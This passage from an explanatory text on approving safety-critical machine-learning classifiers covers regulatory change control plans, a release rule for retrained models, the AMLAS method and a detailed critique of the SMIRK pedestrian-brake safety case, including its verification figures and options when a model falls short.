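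The extra caution slightly delayed good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged about 76% over the run under the more generous of these two policies and 77% when proposals were compared only with the latest version. Sensitivity ended at about 80% in both cases.

Neither policy is reliable if the patients change so much that the better model in one month is the worse one in another. In a simulation of such changes, the stricter policy averaged 69% sensitivity, compared with 71% for making no updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Their simulations used no medical images, so they show how the policies behave but not how often real products decline.

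### Change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. Manufacturers can then make these changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA issued the final version of its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

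StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts that a plan must contain. The examples are for an invented device that flags suspected collapsed lungs on X-rays of adults:

- *A description of the changes.* The manufacturer will retrain the model twice a year on X-rays from additional hospitals.
- *A modification protocol*, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. The new model must reach 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity on fresh images from at least five hospitals.
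- *An impact assessment*, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes. Retraining could make the model miss small collapses, so the protocol includes a separate test for them.

These changes would need different treatment:

| Change to the device | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in a menu | No new submission, with or without a plan |
| Retrain on more X-rays, and pass every test in the protocol | Release the update under the plan |
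| Retrain on more X-rays, and fail one of the tests | Keep the old model |
| Extend the device to children or to CT scans | Ask the FDA for a new review |

The guidance recommends what to put in a plan, but FDA guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. More guidance is likely, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on such plans for software. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes that guidance as an attempt to harmonise national rules.

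Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and documented it in the original assessment. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to check whether a software update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval.

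An authorised plan can still allow a gradual decline in performance if its protocol compares each version only with the one before it. The invented device's fixed minimums for sensitivity and specificity limit this decline, but if its sensitivity had reached 96%, it could fall by 6 percentage points over several updates and the device would still pass every test.

### A release rule

A team can use the following rule to decide whether a retrained model may replace the old one. The retrained model must also meet the original acceptance thresholds.

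1. *Allow no failures on a fixed regression set.* This is a collection of cases that every version must get right, such as a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. The team adds each serious failure from service once a version has corrected it. The set should contain only clear cases, because even a good model will sometimes flip a borderline one. If a new model had a 0.1% chance of failing each of 500 cases independently, it would fail at least one of them 39% of the time. A pass shows only that known faults have not returned.

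2. *Limit negative flips in dangerous classes.* The limit might be 0.5% for pedestrians in the car's path. With 1,000 independent pedestrians, the new model could then miss at most one that the old model found, at 95% confidence. The team should set separate limits for false alarms and for confusions between classes. Labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist may seem less serious than missing the person entirely, but in Tempe the predicted path depended on the label.

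3. *Compare the new model with the first approved version, the latest and the best.* All of them should run on the same fresh images. The best version matters because a product can improve and then decline. Suppose four versions have miss rates of 10%, 6%, 6.9% and 7.8%, and the rule allows an increase of one percentage point. Version 4 passes against versions 1 and 3, but it is 1.8 points worse than version 2. To make this comparison, the team has to keep the old models in a form that it can still run.

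4. *Repeat the condition and heatmap checks.* New errors may be concentrated in one condition. If 50 of the 1,000 images in Update B showed fog and 20 of the 30 negative flips were among them, accuracy in fog could fall by 40 percentage points while overall accuracy rose by one. The new training images may also contain a new shortcut, so the team should repeat its feature-removal tests, even those that the old model passed. For each negative flip in a dangerous class, it should also compare the two models' heatmaps and follow up any difference with a removal test.

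## Making and recording the decision to accept

Before a classifier is accepted, somebody has to show how each test result, heatmap check and comparison between versions supports the claim that the system is safe for its stated use, and somebody else has to judge whether it does. AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components, sets out the order of this argument. SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian brake, is a good example to follow in detail because Borg and colleagues published its complete safety case and software, so readers can check the conclusion against the numbers.

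### The six stages of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues describe what the team must produce at each stage:

| Stage | What the team must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A description of the component, its system and its environment, and the safety requirements it has to meet, in terms that do not depend on machine learning |
| 2. Requirements | Limits on the model's errors, the range of conditions in which they apply, and a check by experts or simulation that they match the stage 1 requirements |
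| 3. Data | Development, internal test and verification data, with a log of where they came from and a check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of the design decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on the verification data, and reasons for considering those data adequate |
| 6. Deployment | A list of assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and the results of tests on the complete system |

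Teams end each stage by building an argument from a template, and they may repeat stages. The first template starts with the claim that the component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. It divides this into claims about development and deployment, and later templates divide those further until a document supports each claim. The templates also state assumptions, including that the engineers responsible for the whole system gave the component the right safety requirements. AMLAS does not test this assumption, so if those engineers missed a hazard, even a complete AMLAS safety case will omit it.

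Verification requires people who did not develop the classifier, as well as a separate set of images, because developers tend to have the same blind spots when they choose test images as when they chose training images. Developers hoping for a release also have little reason to look for the cases their model is most likely to get wrong.

Stage 6 is necessary because the model in the car may differ from the one that passed the verification tests. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The team therefore runs those tests again on that computer.

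### What SMIRK does and where it may operate

SMIRK uses a radar and a camera. When the radar finds an object that the car will reach in less than 4 seconds, the software sends the camera image to a detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images. The anomaly detector is a network that compresses the image and tries to rebuild it. If the copy is poor, the network was probably not trained on anything similar, and SMIRK ignores the detection. Otherwise, the car brakes if the detection passes a few plausibility checks.

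The operating domain is very simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The hazard assessment found two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. If SMIRK brakes when nothing is there, that can also be fatal, and the driver cannot prevent it.

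### Do the thresholds agree with each other?

Borg and colleagues set these limits for the camera component:

- It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It must miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- It must produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it must miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
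- It must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It must process at least ten images a second.

The team adapted most of these from Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements for pedestrian crossings. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the limits on misses and false detections follow earlier research. The team checked that 93% was workable, first in a feasibility study and later in simulated drives, but did not derive any of the limits from a tolerable probability of hitting someone.

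The limit of 7% does not fit the five-image rule. If the detector misses 7% of images independently, the probability of at most one miss in five is:

0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.958

If a detector misses 7% of images and the misses are independent, about 4% of sequences would contain more than one miss, but the rule allows only 1%. If the misses came in long runs, about 7% of sequences would fail. A detector with this miss rate can satisfy the rule only if its misses are more spread out than independent misses would be. With independent misses, it could miss no more than about 3.3% of images.

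Conversely, a detector that missed every fifth image would satisfy the five-image rule but miss 20% of images, almost three times the other limit. The rule also allows any kind of failure in 1% of sequences, so SMIRK could miss one pedestrian in 100 for the whole sequence and still comply. The team therefore needs both limits, and a third on the share of pedestrians for whom the car fails to brake in time.

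### How the team separated the data

All the images come from a simulator. Eight human figures each moved through 616 scenarios, and five simple shapes each crossed the road in 20. The team divided the figures and shapes between the three data sets:

| Data set | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
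| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This is much stricter than dividing the images at random, because the detector has to recognise people it has never seen. One company led the model's development and engineers from another ran the verification, although both companies belonged to the same research project.

The verification set has 208,884 images but only three people, all on the same kind of road in the same light. It provides detailed evidence of how SMIRK handles those three people but very little about how it would handle anyone else.

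### What the verification found

The results for the verification data were as follows:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five with more than one miss | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

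(The first row understates SMIRK's recall because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Dividing by the images that show one gives 99.9% and 98.0%.)

The detector alone fails the limit on false detections. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets that limit but fails the five-image rule as originally written, because its result of 2.3% exceeds the specified limit of 1%. Borg and colleagues compare that result with a limit of 3% and conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement. An assessor should have noticed that the two limits differed.

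SMIRK's misses are also not independent. With the anomaly detector, it misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would fail, but 2.3% do. One likely cause is that SMIRK is designed to keep rejecting an object for the rest of the encounter once it has rejected it. A single wrong rejection can therefore prevent the system from braking for a person at all.

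*Results by group*

The published counts show which people the anomaly detector rejected. These are misses at all distances:

| Group | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 (16%) | 226 (22%) |

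The paper treats children as the most difficult group and examines the results for them closely. Nearly all the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Within 50 metres, it missed the child in only 0.8% of images.

The results for the construction worker needed the same attention. The anomaly detector rejected 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. If each pedestrian figure accounts for a third of the roughly 87,000 pedestrian images in that range, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of the worker's images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average across all the figures is 3.2%. A real system with this fault would be worst at detecting people who work on roads.

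The miss rate for people at the edge of the image also exceeds the limit. Some misses are understandable because these people are only partly in view, but a person stepping into the road from the side appears there first.

The average for false detections is just as misleading. Because 97% of the verification images show a pedestrian, a detector could mistake a fifth of the cubes and pyramids for people and still average only one false detection per 1,000 images. Only about 1,000 of the images show one of these shapes, and subtracting the counts for the three people leaves 456 false detections on those images, so the detector alone was very poor at telling shapes from people. The anomaly detector rejected every shape, so the team could not remove it to stop the wrong rejections.

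*Simulated drives*

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations of speed, distance, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres a second before impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres a second.

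All 25 drives counted as passes, because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. That is a fair test of the camera component, but a test of the car's safety should also set a limit on the speed at impact. SMIRK did not brake for a shape in any of the 13 drives that included one. Repeating the drives with random changes of up to 10% in the settings produced no failures either.

### What SMIRK shows about a real car

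Borg and colleagues are too generous, by their own published requirements, in concluding that they have provided sufficient evidence that SMIRK's machine learning is safe within its operating domain. An assessor who applied the five-image rule as written would have had to reject this version. Applying the 7% limit to each person would also have led an assessor to ask about the construction worker.

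The case shows even less about a real car, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK is only for use in simulators. The simulated scenes contain only what the team adds, so the detector never had to distinguish people from bushes, signposts or shadows. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one. The team expects the requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but it expects the work on data and deployment to change the most.

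The case is still valuable as a model of openness. A reader can trace each requirement to a test and recalculate the results, and doing so reveals the problems above. Few companies publish enough detail to allow this.

### The BSI example

Hawkins's worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, published by the British standards body BSI, follows nearly the same steps for a stop-sign detector but uses photographs of real roads. This creates a problem SMIRK did not have, because the car will drive in Britain but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The team removes the signs Britain does not use and argues that the camera used for the German images is similar enough to the car's.

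British signs may still be missing after the team removes the German ones. One of the example's requirements is to have equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations, and the team cannot assume that a German collection with 43 classes of sign meets it. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data. That may be harmless if the car reacts to all of them in the same way, but the team should say so in the safety case.

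Hawkins gives fewer results than Borg and colleagues. Apart from the haze test, the example has no figures for how many stop signs the detector misses or how far off its positions are, even though the safety requirements limit both. It also doesn't relate the haze limit of 0.5 to the thickness of real fog. The example is useful for learning which documents a team needs, but SMIRK is better for learning how to read the results in them.

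### How much confidence each kind of evidence deserves

Burton and colleagues propose four questions about any measurement that a team offers as evidence of performance. Applied to SMIRK, they give these answers:

| Question | Verification images | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|
| Could it reveal the faults that matter? | Some, such as misses at the edge of the image, but not a reliance on the plain simulated background | Faults in how the parts work together, but only in the chosen encounters |
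| Does it measure something closely related to harm? | Only indirectly, through errors in single images | Yes, because it records collisions |
| Is the sample representative? | Of three figures in one simulated setting | Of selected combinations in the same setting |
| Can the result be extended to other cases? | Not to other people or to real images | Not to a failure rate, because the team chose the encounters |

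The two kinds of evidence partly make up for each other's weaknesses, but both depend on the same simulator. If its pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones, both results will overstate the classifier's performance. A small test with real people on a closed track would increase confidence more than another 200,000 simulated images.

Burton and colleagues conclude that a failed test image points directly to a weakness, but that a good overall score may not reveal a systematic fault. To demonstrate this, they examined a pedestrian detector trained on street photographs and found ten feature maps that responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases. When they covered the lower half of each pedestrian, the same maps responded in only 5% to 25% of cases. Counting misses would not have revealed which part of the body the network was using. However, the experiment measured activity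 inside the network, so it doesn't show how many half-hidden pedestrians the detector would miss.

Heatmaps would do badly on the last question, since a clean heatmap for one image gives little reason to trust the next.

### When the model falls short

A model that misses a threshold may still be usable in some form. The assessor has five main options:

| Option | Main cost | What needs testing again |
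|---|---|---|
| Refuse the model | Delay, and the loss of any accidents it would have prevented | Everything, on new verification data, if the team submits another version |
| Narrow the operating domain | Less use, and a reliable way to keep the system out of the excluded conditions | The method of exclusion, the handover when conditions change, and the average for the new mix of conditions |
| Add a second sensor | Hardware, upkeep and possibly more false alarms | Both sensors on the same encounters, and the complete system |
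| Reject uncertain outputs | More misses, or more interruptions | Misses and false alarms in every condition and group, and what the system does after a rejection |
| Reduce the model to advice | Less protection, and dependence on a person's attention | People using the system, after a new hazard assessment |

*Refusing the model*

The harm done by refusing a system depends on what happens without it. If an automatic emergency brake misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, as long as drivers have not come to rely on it. Braking for nothing creates a new danger. An assessor might therefore accept a moderate miss rate for a driver's aid but be strict about false braking. This argument does not work for a driverless car, because nobody else is there to brake.

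*Narrowing the operating domain*

Hawkins suggests that a team might limit the system to a certain level of fog if verification shows that it cannot handle more, but the car then needs to detect fog. Suppose 5% of the car's driving takes place in dense fog, and the fog monitor misses it 10% of the time. The system would still operate in dense fog for 0.5% of the car's driving, and the safety engineer has to include that in the risk. The car also needs a safe way to hand over control or stop when fog forms during a journey.

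*Adding a sensor*

As on the driverless train, a second sensor reduces misses only if it can trigger the brakes by itself. SMIRK brakes only when its radar and camera both respond, so if the radar missed 1% of pedestrians and the camera independently missed 2%, SMIRK would fail to brake for about 3%. If either sensor could trigger the brakes, SMIRK would fail to brake for 0.02%, or more if the sensors shared any failures, but it would also have more false alarms.

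*Rejecting uncertain outputs*

SMIRK shows that rejection can increase misses. Its anomaly detector reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. SMIRK does nothing when it rejects a detection, so it misses every pedestrian it wrongly rejects.

The system described by Hawkins can instead reject an image that is too dark or noisy, or that comes from a damaged camera. It can then put the vehicle into a safe state, for instance by slowing down. This makes a rejection much less dangerous, but frequent rejections would make the car unpleasant to use and could surprise the drivers behind it. The team should therefore also limit how often the system may reject images.

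*Reducing the model to advice*

If SMIRK only sounded a warning, it could not brake needlessly, but the driver would need time to react. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 27 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels another 29 metres before braking, for a total of about 56. If a pedestrian stepped out 40 metres ahead, automatic braking would stop the car in time, but a driver responding to a warning would brake too late. Tests of the model alone cannot show whether drivers respond in time or keep watching the road.

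Under every option except refusal, the team is proposing a different system from the one that failed, so it needs new evidence for whatever changed. SMIRK's team could retrain the anomaly detector on construction workers, but it could not then use the same worker figure for verification. Each of the eight human figures already appears in one of the three data sets, so a fair test would need new figures.

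### What the record should contain

Somebody who was not involved should be able to read the record years later and understand what the organisation accepted, on what evidence and with what doubts. ISO/PAS 8800 requires several of the necessary documents, including the operating conditions, the safety requirements, the test reports and a list of known weaknesses with the conditions in which they occur. The decision itself can fit on a few pages that refer to them. This is an outline for an invented pedestrian brake:

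| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and scope | Accepted for automatic braking on dry rural roads, in daylight, up to 70 km/h |
| Exact version | Model 4.2 with a score cut-off of 0.45, and the camera, computer and software library used in the final test |
| Thresholds | Each limit, where it came from, when the team set it, and the reason for any later change |
| Evidence | Every verification attempt, including failures, with the number of independent cases and the confidence bound for each condition |
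| Known weaknesses | Misses one in five people at the edge of the image; performance in rain not determined |
| Conditions of use | A driver who can brake at any time; no more than 200 cars in the first six months |
| People | Who built the model, who tested it, who made the decision, and any objections |
| Review and withdrawal | The date of the next review, the grounds for suspending the system, and who can do so |

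The entry for people can be the hardest to fill in. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project removed most traces of which partner had done what. That was a reasonable compromise for a research demonstrator, but if nobody will sign the decision for a product on the road, that strongly suggests the evidence is not good enough.

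*Grounds for withdrawing acceptance*

The organisation should write down the grounds for withdrawal when it accepts the model, because it will be harder to agree on them once customers depend on the product. At a minimum, it should suspend or review the system if:

- the number of serious failures in service exceeds a stated limit;
- an assumption no longer holds, for example because a supplier changes the camera or the cars start to drive in cities;
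- someone finds a fault in the evidence, such as verification images that were also in the training data;
- a new hazard appears that the original assessment did not include;
- a condition of use lapses, such as the driver's supervision.

A new version of the model needs its own approval, whether through a new assessment or under a change plan agreed in advance.

The team needs to calculate the limit on failures. Suppose the system may miss at most 2 in 10,000 pedestrians and the fleet encounters 10,000 a month. A system that just meets the target would have six or more misses in a given month only 1.7% of the time, so six is a sensible threshold for suspending it. With monthly checks, the chance of wrongly suspending such a system at least once in a year is about 18%. This may be acceptable, because the alternative is to wait for more people to be hit. The team should still investigate every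 miss, since a single miss can reveal a fault that causes many others.

Accuracy figures will not show every new hazard. Paterson and colleagues mention a system, already in clinical use, that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. Its deployment led the team to reopen the hazard analysis. The model could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a test of the classification would count that as a success.

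The organisation must also be able to withdraw the model in practice. Paterson and colleagues expect the wider system to have a fallback, such as another component or a more limited mode, to use if monitoring shows that the model no longer meets its requirements. The organisation should test that fallback before release and name someone who can order the switch to it without first proving that the model is unsafe.
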